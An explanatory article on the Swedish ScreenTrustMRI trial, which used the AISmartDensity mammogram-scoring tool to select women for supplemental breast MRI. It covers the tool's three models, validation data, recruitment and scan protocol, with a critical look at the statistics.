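# The ScreenTrustMRI trial: using AI to choose women for breast MRI after a normal mammogram

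## Why mammograms miss some cancers and what MRI adds

ScreenTrustMRI is a randomised trial of a way to find breast cancers that screening has missed. Researchers at Karolinska Institutet and Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm wanted to know whether an AI tool could use mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) that radiologists had passed as normal to identify the women who would gain most from an extra scan by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). According to Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, the tool scored the mammograms of 59,810 women, and 1,315 of those with high scores were randomly assigned to either an offer of MRI or ordinary screening alone. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that late detection over the next 27 months was 26.1 per 1,000 women without the MRI and 4.8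 per 1,000 with it. Late detection means a cancer found between two screening rounds, an invasive tumour (one that has grown into the surrounding tissue) larger than 15 mm, or cancer in the lymph nodes.

A gap that wide can only open up if a normal mammogram leaves a fair number of cancers behind, and it does.

### What a normal result means in Sweden

Sweden's national programme invites women aged 40 to 74 to a mammogram about every two years. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the trial at Karolinska and describe the screening routine there in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Staff take two X-ray views of each breast, one from above and one at a slant. Two radiologists read the images in turn, and the second can see what the first decided. If either flags the examination, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether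 to call the woman back for further tests. Screening for the general population does not include ultrasound, MRI or tomosynthesis (a series of X-rays that a computer builds into thin slices).

Yue Liu and colleagues wrote in a 2024 paper that Swedish radiologists mark each mammogram only as normal or abnormal. The radiologists do not grade breast density, so a woman with a normal mammogram does not learn how easy or hard her images were to read. Strand (2026), the trial's senior author, reprints the paper in a report to the Swedish breast cancer association.

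Some of these women will develop symptoms before their next appointment. An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a normal screening mammogram and before the next planned one. Salim and colleagues put interval cancers at around 30% of all cancers in screened women. For Sweden, they report roughly 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5 per 1,000 found by screening.

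Interval cancers also tend to be larger and more aggressive than cancers found at screening. In an earlier Stockholm series that Salim and colleagues cite, they averaged 19.6 mm, compared with 15.8 mm for screen-detected cancers. Delay explains only part of this. In *Tumor phenotype and breast density in distinct categories of interval cancer*, Domingo, Salas and colleagues (2014) compared Spanish screen-detected cancers with interval cancers, including a separate group that had not been visible on the screening mammogram. About 20% of that group were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors most breast cancer drugs target, compared with 10% of the screen-detected cancers. An earlier scan can find such a tumour when it is smaller, but it doesn't change the tumour's type.

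### How a cancer gets past the mammogram

The most useful breakdown comes from the same Spanish programme. Blanch, Sala and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes*, started with 1,653 interval cancers among 645,764 women and obtained both the screening mammogram and the later diagnostic one for 1,012 of the cancers. Panels of three experienced radiologists read each screening mammogram alone, then compared it with the diagnostic mammogram and sorted the cancer into one of four types.

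| Type of interval cancer | What the radiologists saw | Share of the 1,012 | Came to light within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet visible ("true interval") | Nothing suspicious on the screening mammogram, even in hindsight | 48.2% | 19.6% |
| Missed ("false negative") | A suspicious abnormality on the screening mammogram | 23.2% | 32.3% |
| Minimal signs | Something detectable but non-specific on the screening mammogram | 17.2% | 30.5% |
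| Hidden ("occult") | Nothing on either mammogram, although the woman had symptoms | 11.3% | 42.1% |

An extra scan soon after the mammogram might have caught the missed, minimal-sign and hidden cancers, which make up 523 of the 1,012, or 52%. In the Stockholm trial, nearly all the MRI appointments fell within three months of the mammogram. The missed and minimal-sign cancers had left a trace on the screening mammogram, so the tumours were already there for a more sensitive scan to find. It is less certain that the hidden tumours were present at screening. X-rays did not show them even when they caused symptoms, so a clear screening mammogram is no evidence that they were absent, and 42% of them surfaced within a year, which suggests that many were present.

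The not-yet-visible cancers are harder to judge. Some had probably not begun to grow, or were too small for any scan to detect. Others may have been large enough to show on MRI but not on X-rays, and two mammograms are not enough to tell these cases apart. About a fifth of them, 96 cancers, were diagnosed within 12 months. Domingo and colleagues found that invasive tumours of this type measured 25 mm on average at diagnosis, so it seems unlikely that all the early ones began growing after the mammogram. Adding those 96 to the 523 would raise the share that a prompt MRI might have found to about 61%. This rough estimate applies to screened women in general. A group that software selected partly for faint signs of cancer should contain more tumours that are already present, and so more that MRI can find.

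The Spanish shares are only a guide, because the mammograms date from 2000 to 2006 and 93% of those behind the classified interval cancers were on film, whereas Karolinska's are digital. A radiologist who knows where the cancer turned up will also more readily see something there on the older image. Blanch and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting depended on subjective judgement.

### Density and masking

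Breast density is the amount of fibrous and glandular tissue on a mammogram. Fat lets most X-rays through and looks dark. Fibrous and glandular tissue absorbs more of them and looks white, as does a tumour. Normal tissue can therefore hide a tumour, an effect known as masking.

*Volumetric breast density affects performance of digital screening mammography* covers 111,898 examinations at one Dutch screening unit, where software sorted the breasts into four density categories. In the fattiest breasts, screening caught 85.7% of the cancers found either at screening or in the interval afterwards, compared with 61.0% in the densest. Between those two categories, the interval cancer rate rose from 0.7 to 4.4 per 1,000 examinations, and false alarms rose from 11.2 to 23.8 per 1,000. The gap persisted with digital mammography, although radiologists had hoped the technology would close it, as the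 review *Dense breasts and women's health* recalls.

Masking accounts for only part of that sixfold rise. Mistry, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Breast Density on Screening Performance*, describe density as an independent risk factor for breast cancer as well as a major influence on how well mammography works, and the Dutch figures allow a rough separation of the two. Dividing each interval cancer rate by the share of cancers that screening failed to catch gives a total of about 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the fattiest breasts and 11 in the densest. So the densest breasts had a little over twice as many cancers, and mammography let through a share of them nearly three times as large. (The calculation makes no allowance for age.)

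In the Spanish data, breast density was most strongly associated with hidden tumours, as masking would predict. After adjustment for age and other factors, the ratio of hidden tumours to cancers found at screening was almost five times as high in extremely dense breasts as in the least dense. For not-yet-visible cancers, the corresponding ratio was 1.67 times as high, and for minimal-sign cancers Blanch and colleagues found no clear link with density. Researchers have proposed that the association with not-yet-visible cancers could also come from masking, or from tumours growing faster in dense tissue.

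Women with very dense breasts are at higher risk, and DENSE, a Dutch randomised trial, offered MRI to this group. But they accounted for only 8% of the Dutch examinations, and multiplying the rates by the size of each category shows that they had only about one in six of the interval cancers. The Spanish share is almost the same, 16.4%, on a different density scale. A rule based on extreme density would not have offered MRI to the women who had the other five-sixths.

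### How MRI shows a tumour

Unlike a mammogram, contrast-enhanced MRI detects the new, leaky blood vessels that a growing tumour causes to form around it. Before the scan, staff inject a compound of the metal gadolinium into a vein. The compound escapes through the leaky vessels into the surrounding tissue faster than it does elsewhere. There it shortens the T1 time, which is how long hydrogen nuclei in the tissue take to settle after a radio pulse. As *A Review of Breast Imaging for Timely Diagnosis of Disease* explains, this makes the spot look brighter on images tuned to T1.

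How quickly tissue brightens and fades can also help identify cancer. The Karolinska protocol took 12 minutes and recorded seven sets of images, from the moment of injection to six minutes after it. Subtracting an image taken before the contrast arrives from a later one removes most of what was already bright and leaves the tissue that took up the contrast. *Screening BRCA1 and BRCA2 Mutation Carriers for Breast Cancer* reports that about half of invasive cancers brighten and fade early, because contrast enters and leaves a tumour with many blood vessels faster than it does normal tissue. Radiologists also look at shape, such as spiky or irregular edges.

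Because the MRI signal depends on blood supply, dense tissue does not hide a tumour as it does on an X-ray. Density still has some effect, since normal glandular tissue also takes up some contrast. The trial's radiologists graded this background in every woman from minimal to marked. The choice of contrast agent also matters. The review *Contrast Agents in Breast MRI* cites a comparison by Gilbert and colleagues in moderately dense breasts, where MRI detected 91 to 97% of cancers with one gadolinium compound and 77 to 85% with another. The second compound was hardly better than mammography and ultrasound, which detected 72 to 85%. MRI is better at showing invasive cancer than cancer in situ, which is still confined to the ducts and tends to take up less contrast.

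According to *Influence of dominant sequence artifacts on generative AI for virtual contrast-enhancement*, contrast-enhanced MRI has the highest reported sensitivity of any imaging method for invasive breast cancer. In a *JAMA Network Open* study covered by AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026), MRI screening of high-risk women found more early-stage cancers than mammography but did not lower the rate of advanced ones. Because finding more cancers early does not guarantee that fewer are found late, late detection was a good choice of main outcome for the Stockholm trial.

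Health services do not offer MRI to everyone because they could not staff it or easily pay for it. Salim and colleagues cite a shortage of qualified staff and the expense of the machines, and in their cost comparison they assume that one MRI costs as much as ten mammograms. Scanning all 59,810 women in the trial's source population at 12 minutes each would take about 12,000 hours of machine time, not counting the time between patients. *Is the Level of Contrast Enhancement on Contrast-Enhanced Mammography (CEM)* notes that MRI also usually means an extra visit. Some women cannot have MRI, and the trial did not scan women who were pregnant or breastfeeding, for example.

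### The measures used for a test

Radiologists describe breast images with BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. It has two scales that are easy to confuse. The density grade describes normal tissue and runs from A (almost all fat) to D (extremely dense). The suspicion score describes how strongly the radiologist suspects cancer and runs from 1 (nothing found) to 5 (very probably cancer). A woman with extremely dense breasts and no suspicious findings would have density D and a suspicion score of 1.

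In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, 559 of the women assigned to MRI had the scan. Radiologists gave 95 of them a suspicion score of 3 or more, which meant further tests. Doctors took biopsies from 71, and 36 had cancer.

MRI found 36 cancers in 559 examinations, a cancer detection rate of 64 per 1,000 examinations. The figure is uncertain because there were so few cancers (95% confidence interval 47 to 88). Salim and colleagues cite a study of women aged 40 to 70 at average risk in which supplemental MRI found 22.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Even that is about three times the 7 per 1,000 that would be found in Sweden over one screening cycle, either as interval cancers or at the next mammogram. The populations differ, but MRI evidently finds some cancers well before they would otherwise be detected, and possibly some that would never have caused harm, so a high detection rate is not in itself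 a benefit.

Positive predictive value is the share of women flagged by a test who turn out to have cancer. It was 38% among the 95 women whom the radiologists flagged on MRI and 51% among the 71 who had a biopsy. The AI had flagged all 559 women, so its positive predictive value was 6.4% for cancers that MRI could confirm.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score ranks women with cancer above women without it, without using a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. Suppose two women with cancer score 9 and 5, and three women without it score 7, 3 and 2. The woman with cancer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score that ranked women at random would have an AUC of about 0.5. Unlike positive predictive value, AUC does not depend on how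 common the cancer is, so a score with a good AUC can still flag mostly women without cancer when few of those screened have the disease.

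## How the AI scores a normal mammogram

AISmartDensity, the trial's AI tool, turns the four X-ray images of a mammogram into a single score. Researchers at Karolinska Institutet and KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm developed it to run after the radiologists have read the mammogram. The trial invited the high-score group, which consists of women with a normal mammogram and a score that passes a fixed cut-off.

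The AI's score combines the outputs of three models. One measures signs of cancer in the images, another estimates how easily the breast tissue could hide a tumour, and the third estimates the woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years. The 2024 *Radiology* paper that introduced the tool, reprinted by Strand, cites the Spanish classification of interval cancers as a reason to score more than signs of cancer.

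### The three models

All three models are convolutional neural networks, programs that pass an image through many layers of small numerical filters to produce a score. The developers supply images with known answers, called labels, and training gradually adjusts the filters until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. What a network measures therefore depends heavily on the images and labels used to train it.

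| Model | Question | Network | Training images | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer signs | Do the images show signs of a cancer now? | ResNet-34, combined with Lunit's Insight MMG | 54,888 women, with and without cancer | Current cancer or normal |
| Masking | How hard would it be to rule out a tumour in this breast? | ResNet-34 | 9,523 women, no visible tumours | Difficulty from 1 to 8, as judged by radiologists |
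| Risk | Will the woman have a breast cancer diagnosis within five years? | EfficientNet-B3 | 34,306 women, no current cancer | Diagnosed within five years or still healthy |

ResNet-34 is a standard image network with 34 layers, and EfficientNet-B3 is a later network designed to be more accurate with less computation. Most of the training images came from the Cohort of Screen-Aged Women (CSAW), a collection of mammograms from the Stockholm region. To score cancer signs, the developers combined their own model with Insight MMG, a commercial cancer detector from Lunit. Their cancer signs model and their risk model each combine five separately trained networks. All the models also score slightly altered copies of each image, which makes the result steadier.

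The developers had tried training a single network on every mammogram from women who later had cancer. *Decoupling Inherent Risk and Early Cancer Signs* (Liu, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which they trained the same type of network on three selections of images. For cancer signs, they used images of the breast that developed cancer, taken within a year of the diagnosis. For long-term risk, they used earlier images of that breast and images of the woman's other breast, which usually has no cancer but has had the same genes and environment. The third selection contained all of these images. They worried that up to 31% of the images in such a mixture might already show signs of the tumour, and that these easy cases would dominate the training.

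For cancers diagnosed between one month and one year after the mammogram, the AUC was 0.71 for the cancer signs network and 0.62 for the risk network. For cancers more than five years away, the risk network did better, with an AUC of 0.61 against 0.56. The network trained on all the images had an AUC of 0.72 for the earlier cancers and 0.58 for the later ones, so mixing the images didn't reduce short-term performance and reduced long-term performance only a little. A better reason for keeping the networks separate is that they consistently identified different future cancers when Liu and colleagues compared the top 5% of scores from each. In maps of which parts of the image influenced the score, the influence was concentrated in tumour-like spots for the cancer signs network and spread across the breast for the risk network.

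The masking model is the most unusual of the three, because its training images contain no visible tumours and its labels are radiologists' opinions. For *CSAW-M*, Sorkhei, Azavedo and colleagues (2021) took one image per woman, using the healthy breast if she had cancer. Five radiologists from the Stockholm region, with between two and more than 30 years' experience in breast imaging, then compared the images in pairs and chose the one in which it would be harder to be certain that there was no tumour. Software used these choices to place each new image on a scale of eight levels. The first comparison, with an image near the middle of the scale, ruled out half the levels, and two more comparisons settled the level.

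The radiologists had never done this task before, and they often disagreed. On the 497 test images that all five graded, each radiologist's grades differed from the group's median by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average. They agreed less about the hardest images than about the easiest. Each training image has a label from only one radiologist, so the training labels reflect these differences of opinion.

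Still, the networks that Sorkhei and colleagues trained on these labels did well by some measures. The better one ranked the test images more like the group median than any single radiologist did, even though each radiologist's grades had helped set that median. It did much worse on the two hardest levels than on the two easiest, which matters because women with hard-to-read images are the ones who might need MRI. In one example, the radiologists gave a high grade to a breast with fairly little dense tissue, but the networks graded it too low, which suggested to the developers that the networks relied too heavily on density.

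The network's masking scores also predicted interval cancers, which were not used in its training. The AUC was 0.63, somewhat better than the 0.59 for the percentage of dense tissue, and the odds of an interval cancer were 3.2 times as high in the top quarter of scores as in the bottom quarter. AISmartDensity's masking model uses the same type of network and the same public images, so these figures are a reasonable guide to its performance. An AUC of 0.63 is still low, however, so masking alone is a weak predictor of who has a cancer.

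### Combining the scores

The three models produce scores on different scales, so the developers standardise them first. The usual way to do this is to subtract the average score in a reference population and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

standardised score = (woman's score − average score) / standard deviation

A standardised score of 0 is average, and a score of 2 is two standard deviations above average. Without this step, the model with the widest range of scores would have the most influence on the total. The developers then give the three standardised scores equal weight.

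Suppose, using invented numbers, that cancer signs scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and woman A scores 0.20. Her standardised score is (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.05, or 2.0. The table adds her masking and risk scores and the scores of two more women, all invented, and compares each woman's total with the trial's cut-off of 1.97. It leaves out the adjustment for age.

| Invented case | Cancer signs | Masking | Risk | Sum | Above 1.97? |
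|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Woman B | −0.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Woman C | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | No |

Woman B passes although her images show fewer signs of cancer than average, because her mammograms are hard to read and her risk is high. Woman C's images look more suspicious, but they are easy to read, which lowers her total. This is partly reasonable, since two radiologists had a clear view of her images and judged them normal. But the outcome depends on the weights. If cancer signs counted double, woman B would score 1.8 and woman C 2.8, and woman C would be the better candidate for MRI. The *Radiology* paper lists equal weighting among its limitations and suggests that a more sophisticated combination might do better.

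The two 2024 papers describe the combined score differently. The *Radiology* paper defines it as the mean of the three standardised scores, with a range from 0 to 1. Salim and colleagues, reporting on the trial, also mention an average but then define the score as an age-adjusted sum. Using a mean instead of a sum doesn't change the women's ranking, because it only divides every total by three. The range from 0 to 1 could matter. The developers may have rescaled only the final score, or they may have rescaled each model's output separately, which would change how much each model contributes.

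The age adjustment could matter more. According to the *Radiology* paper, the risk model takes age into account, so the tool tends to select women who are older than average, and it might be better to recalibrate it towards younger women. The trial's adjustment may have been that correction. But the same paper also uses "age-adjusted" for density measures to which the researchers added age as a predictor, which could favour older women. Salim and colleagues do not specify in their methods which kind of adjustment they used. The published tests of the tool may therefore have used a slightly different formula from the trial's.

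The cut-off of 1.97 must belong to the trial's version, since it lies outside a scale that stops at 1. The developers set it on their older data to select the top 8% of scores. They chose 8% because about that share of women have extremely dense breasts, so selecting women by AI score or by density would require about the same number of MRI scans. A fixed cut-off lets the hospital decide about each woman as soon as her images are ready, without ranking her against others. However, the share of women above the cut-off can change if the women or the images change, and in the trial it was 6.9%.

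### The test on old mammograms

The trial had finished recruiting by the time the *Radiology* paper appeared in April 2024. The paper describes how the tool performed on mammograms taken at Karolinska University Hospital between 2008 and 2015. The test set was 2,043 women whose images the researchers had not used to train their own models. Of these women, 258 were diagnosed with breast cancer between two months and three years after a normal mammogram, 130 with interval cancers and 128 with cancers found at the next screening round. The other 1,785 women stayed healthy.

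The researchers used software to measure breast density in the same images. They tried four density measures, and the area of dense tissue combined with the woman's age had the highest AUC. The table compares this measure with AISmartDensity, using the top 8% of scores on each.

| Measure | AISmartDensity | Dense area and age |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Later cancers in the top 8% | 152 of 455 (33%) | 57 of 455 (13%) |
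| Positive predictive value | 2.91% | 1.09% |
| Interval cancers in the top 8% | 41 of 130 (32%) | 17 of 130 (13%) |
| Next-round cancers in the top 8% | 111 of 325 (34%) | 40 of 325 (12%) |
| Cancers that count as late detection in the top 8% | 96 of 259 (37%) | 40 of 259 (15%) |

The last row comes closest to the trial's main outcome, because the paper defines advanced cancer the same way the trial defines late detection. It also shows that even if MRI found every tumour in the top 8%, 63% of the late-detected cancers would be in women who were never offered a scan.

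Across the whole test population, 0.70% of examinations preceded a cancer. The AI's positive predictive value of 2.91% is about four times that rate, while the density measure's is about one and a half times. Still, 97 of every 100 women the AI selected had no cancer diagnosis within three years.

Density was a poor predictor here. Dense area alone had an AUC of 0.53 and the percentage of dense tissue had 0.51, hardly better than chance. Adding age raised them to 0.61 and 0.60. AJMC (2026) describes a deep-learning model from other researchers that was also substantially better than radiologists' density grades at predicting cancer over five years.

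AuntMinnie's *AI helps select patients for supplemental breast cancer screening* also reports the paper's estimate that using the AI score could have saved 1,579 years of life, compared with 675 for the best density measure. The researchers calculated this without observing any deaths. For each later cancer in the top 8%, they multiplied the years between the woman's age and 85 by 0.41, the fall in mortality that a Swedish study attributed to mammography. The estimate is therefore a count of those cancers that gives more weight to younger women.

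### What resampling does to the figures

The table counts 455 cancers, although only 258 women had one, because the researchers resampled the data. Cancer was far too common in the original sample, at 126 per 1,000 women, which would have inflated the positive predictive value. They therefore drew repeatedly from the same women to match the Swedish rates of interval and next-round cancers. The 130 interval cancers stayed at 130, the 128 next-round cancers became 325, and the 1,785 healthy women became 64,870 examinations, an average of about 36 each.

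Resampling makes the balance realistic but adds no information, because the copies of a woman's mammogram are identical. The 5,074 examinations that scored in the top 8% and had no later cancer come from only about 140 different women. The *Radiology* paper reports that 2 of the 455 cancers fell in the lowest 8% of scores, and suggests that women with such low scores might safely skip a screening round. Both were next-round cancers, so they could be one woman's cancer drawn twice.

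The paper's 95% confidence interval for the AUC is 0.72 to 0.72, which is much too narrow for 258 women with cancer. A standard approximation based on the original women gives roughly 0.68 to 0.76. On the same basis, the AI score's top 8% could include about 27% to 40% of later cancers, with a positive predictive value of 2.4% to 3.5%. The density measure's share of cancers could be about 8% to 17%. The ranges for the two shares are far enough apart that the AI score's lead over density is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of that lead is less certain than the paper's figures suggest.

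### Where the score is weak

Pathologists grade a cancer by how abnormal its cells look, and high-grade cancers tend to grow and spread faster. AISmartDensity's top 8% of scores included 39% of the low-grade cancers diagnosed later and 37% of the medium-grade ones, but only 16% of the high-grade ones (19 of 116). Ranking women by their percentage of dense tissue found almost as many high-grade cancers (18 of 116). The AI score therefore had almost no advantage over this simpler measure for the cancers that are probably most urgent to find.

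One likely reason is that a fast-growing tumour was still tiny or absent when the woman had her normal mammogram, so the cancer signs model had nothing to detect. However, another 71 of the 116 high-grade cancers were in women who scored in the top half but outside the top 8%. A lower cut-off would have included more of these women, but would also have required many more scans.

The score also selected fewer of the 42 later in situ cancers than percentage density did (11 compared with 13). The paper reports this difference as statistically significant (P = .003), but a gap of two cancers could easily be chance. Missing some in situ cancers may not matter much, since many grow slowly and some would never cause harm.

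It is harder to judge how well the tool would work elsewhere. The researchers trained and tested it almost entirely on women from the Stockholm region. The test used only mammograms from Hologic machines, and the trial used Hologic machines too. Networks can pick up on the contrast and texture that a manufacturer's machines give to an image, so a cut-off set on one make may select too many or too few women on another. Salim and colleagues acknowledge this problem but slightly overstate it when they say that all the tool's training images came from Hologic equipment. The *Radiology* paper lists two small public collections among the training data for cancer signs, and one of them consists of scanned film from the United States. These collections added only a few thousand images to one of the tool's three models, so they give little reassurance that it would work elsewhere.

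The researchers had no information on race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the score works equally well across racial and ethnic groups. Strand (2025), in *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, argues that developers must validate such models separately on each population and each type of mammography equipment. Researchers have gone further in testing other scores across populations and equipment. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a British study of Mirai, an AI risk model, at two screening centres with two mammography systems. The study included 134,217 women, who had 524 interval cancers among them.

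Tests by researchers with no stake in AISmartDensity would also help. Its developers carried out the 2024 evaluation, and two of them hold shares in ClearScanAI, a company that one of them founded based on this work.

### Whether the tool needs three models

The retrospective data give little reason to include masking and risk in the score. Salim and colleagues write that, judged by AUC, the cancer signs score alone seems just as good as the combined score.

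This fits the 2020 experiment, in which the cancer signs network did clearly better than the risk network for cancers diagnosed within a year. Cancer detectors also do fairly well over longer periods. In a comparison by Arasu and colleagues, covered in Strand's 2025 review, three detectors had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.65 for cancer within five years, close to Mirai's 0.67. Equal weighting may also be part of the problem, because it gives masking and risk two-thirds of the total weight. If they are weaker predictors, diluting the cancer signs score could roughly cancel out what they add.

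The trial selects women for MRI only from those with the top few per cent of scores, so two tools with the same AUC can select quite different women.

The trial's first MRI results offer some support for the combined score. Of the 36 cancers that MRI found, 16 were in women whose masking or risk score was higher than their cancer signs score. Salim and colleagues attribute the discrepancy with the retrospective data to what each study counted as a cancer. The retrospective data counted cancers diagnosed within three years, while the trial counted tumours that MRI could detect soon after the mammogram. They believe that combining the three models makes the tool more robust.

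Their explanation is plausible. About 70% of the cancers in the resampled data came to light at the next screening round, in most cases presumably because the tumour had become visible on a mammogram. A slow-growing tumour behind dense tissue might stay hidden at that round too, and the woman would then count as healthy. The retrospective test would therefore tend to undervalue the masking score, whereas MRI would find the tumour. The detection rates also suggest that the two studies counted different things: women in the top 8% had 29 later cancers per 1,000 examinations over three years in the retrospective test, while MRI found 64 per 1,000 more or less at once. (The women who had MRI were volunteers, which may account for some of the difference.)

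The 16 cancers are weaker evidence than they might seem, though. A woman with a masking score of 2.1 and a cancer signs score of 2.0 would be one of the 16, even though her cancer signs score alone would probably have selected her. If the three scores were interchangeable, masking or risk would be highest in about two-thirds of the 36 women, or 24. One of those two was highest in only 16, so cancer signs was highest more often than expected by chance.

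The MRI results also can't show how a simpler tool would have done. Women like the invented woman C, with a high cancer signs score but a total below the cut-off, had no MRI in the trial, so nobody knows how many tumours it would have found in them. The researchers could get part of the answer by ranking all the women in the source population on cancer signs alone, selecting the same number as before, and comparing how many later cancers occurred among the women each method selected. They would have to allow for the women whose cancers MRI had already found.

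Separate scores could still be useful even if adding them together gains little. The *Radiology* paper suggests that a high cancer signs score could prompt a radiologist to look at the mammogram again, while a high masking or risk score would be a better reason for another kind of scan. The trial treated every score above 1.97 the same way, whichever model had raised it.

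## From a high score to an MRI scan

A score above the cut-off made a woman eligible for the trial, but only about one in seven women who scored that high had an MRI. The hospital failed to invite some, two-thirds of those it invited did not take part, and half of the volunteers went into the control group.

### From 88,844 women to 559 scans

Karolinska University Hospital enrolled women from 1 April 2021 to 7 April 2023. The table follows the flow chart from the trial's 2024 paper, which Strand (2026) reprints in *Forskningsrapport*.

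| Step | Women | Who left before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 88,844 | 22,042 not attending regular screening; 5,252 with breast implants; 1,710 without a complete AI score; 486 recalled by the radiologists |
| Normal mammogram, scored by the AI | 59,354 | 55,251 below the cut-off |
| High score | 4,103 | 282 whom the hospital failed to invite |
| Invited | 3,821 | 2,506 who did not consent |
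| Randomised | 1,315 | 652 assigned to ordinary screening alone |
| Assigned to MRI | 663 | 90 who did not attend; 14 who could not safely have MRI |
| Scanned | 559 | |

Two numbers in the right-hand column differ from those in the chart, which shows 55,533 women below the cut-off and 2,788 who did not consent. Both chart figures include the 282 high-score women who were not invited because the hospital processed their images too late. The table includes those women only once.

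The largest early exclusion was of examinations done outside regular screening, presumably including those of women under surveillance for a high hereditary risk or an earlier cancer, who already get extra imaging. The trial also left out women who had noticed a lump. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Using AI to Select Women for Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists earlier breast cancer as another reason for exclusion, yet 22 of the 559 women scanned reported having had it. They may have returned to ordinary screening after treatment, and Salim and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not specifically test the tool in such women.

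The count of 486 recalled women seems too low. About 66,800 of the women came for regular screening, and at the Swedish rate of 5 cancers per 1,000 women, mammography would find about 334 cancers among them. If only 486 women were recalled, about two-thirds of them would have had cancer, far more than is usual for mammography. The hospital may have removed other recalled women at a different step.

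The 2026 figures differ slightly again. Gudmundsson reports that the tool scored 59,810 women and gave 4,555 of them (7.6%) a high score, whereas the 2024 paper reports 59,354 and 4,103 (6.9%). The high-score group grew by 452, while the number below the cut-off rose by only four. Gudmundsson gives no reason for the change. Both accounts have 1,315 women randomised, so the share of high-score women who took part falls from 32% to 29%.

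### Who qualified and who agreed

The researchers planned to adjust for age by multiplying each woman's score by (110 − age)/70, so that younger and older women would have MRI in similar proportions. This formula is in the trial's registration but not in the 2024 papers. The factor is 1 at age 40 and 0.57 at age 70. If the cut-off of 1.97 applied after this step, a 40-year-old needed an unadjusted score of 1.97 to qualify, and a 70-year-old needed about 3.4. The women scanned had a median age of 56; 23% were in their forties and 13% were 70 or over.

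The plan included a second condition, that a woman's masking score had to exceed the median for mammograms taken at the hospital between 1 and 24 March 2021, just before the trial began. Salim and colleagues mention only the cut-off for the combined score. If the trial applied the masking condition, a woman whose images were easier to read than average could not qualify, however suspicious the AI rated them.

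Of the 3,821 women invited by letter, 1,315 (34%) gave written consent. The researchers had planned for 2,500 participants, which would have required 65% of the invited women to agree. With about half the intended number of participants, the trial has fewer cancers to compare, so its results are less precise.

The trial randomised women only after they had agreed to take part, so both groups consist of volunteers and low consent does not make the comparison between them unfair. But it does affect how far the results apply to the other high-score women. Salim and colleagues suggest that volunteers may have more cancer than average, for example because a cancer in the family has made them more aware of the risk. About 19% of the scanned women who answered the question about family history had a relative with breast cancer. But the trial had already excluded women with the strongest family histories,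 and the paper gives no matching figure for the women who declined.

The researchers could check part of this, because the hospital had an age, a mammogram and an AI score for every woman it invited. If the volunteers had higher scores than the women who declined, for instance, scanning the whole high-score group would probably find fewer cancers per 1,000 than the trial did.

Uptake would also matter to a health service adopting the approach. At the trial's rates of consent and attendance, only 29% of invited women would have a scan. A routine offer might attract more women, since those joining the trial had to accept research procedures and a 50% chance of getting no MRI.

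### How the trial assigned women to MRI

A study administrator who had no part in reading the images assigned the women to groups using random numbers generated in Microsoft Excel. The trial did not use blocks, which keep the groups equal in size by balancing each small batch of women who enrol, or stratification, which balances the groups separately within categories such as age bands.

This is a legitimate method, and in a trial of more than a thousand women it usually produces similar groups. The split of 663 to 652 is well within the range expected by chance. But a spreadsheet gives less protection than an independent randomisation service because it does not by itself keep a record of every draw. The 2024 paper describes only the women who had MRI, so it does not show whether the two groups were similar in age, AI score or family history.

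The women and their doctors knew who was having MRI. Women in the control group also knew that they had been eligible for a study of extra scans, which may have made some of them quicker to report symptoms. This could have affected the control group's results, because the main outcome depends partly on when women seek help. However, reporting symptoms sooner could just as well lead to a smaller tumour at diagnosis as add an interval cancer to the count.

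Only the women assigned to MRI received a questionnaire about reasons they might not be able to have the scan, such as pregnancy. It identified 14 women with such a reason. The control group should contain about as many, but nobody had reason to look for them. A fair comparison therefore has to include all 663 women assigned to MRI, even though 104 of them (16%) had no scan. Leaving out those 104 would compare women who were able and willing to have the scan with a control group that includes some who would not have been.

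### The scan

Each woman had one screening MRI on a 3-tesla GE Signa Premier scanner. The 12-minute protocol began with a quick set of images for positioning, followed by T2-weighted images. Fluid looks bright on T2-weighted images, which helps radiologists recognise harmless cysts. The rest of the scan tracked the contrast as it entered and left the tissue.

The scanner recorded four of the seven sets of contrast images in the first 97 seconds, when tumours tend to brighten most quickly. To work that fast, it reused some data from neighbouring sets, a technique called view-sharing. It also separated the fat signal from the water signal, because fat is naturally bright on these images and could obscure the contrast. The slices were 1.4 mm thick, so a 13 mm tumour, the median size found in the trial, would extend across about nine of them.

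Software turned the subtraction images at 97 seconds into one flat picture by keeping only the brightest point along each line of sight. This picture gives radiologists an overview of anything that has taken up contrast, and they can then examine the individual slices.

### The two radiologists

Fredrik Strand, the trial's principal investigator, and Dimitra Ntoula, his co-author on the 2024 paper, read the scans. They had four and five years' experience of reading breast MRI. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment and had instructions to discuss any marked disagreement. If a woman had more than one suspicious spot, the most suspicious one determined her score.

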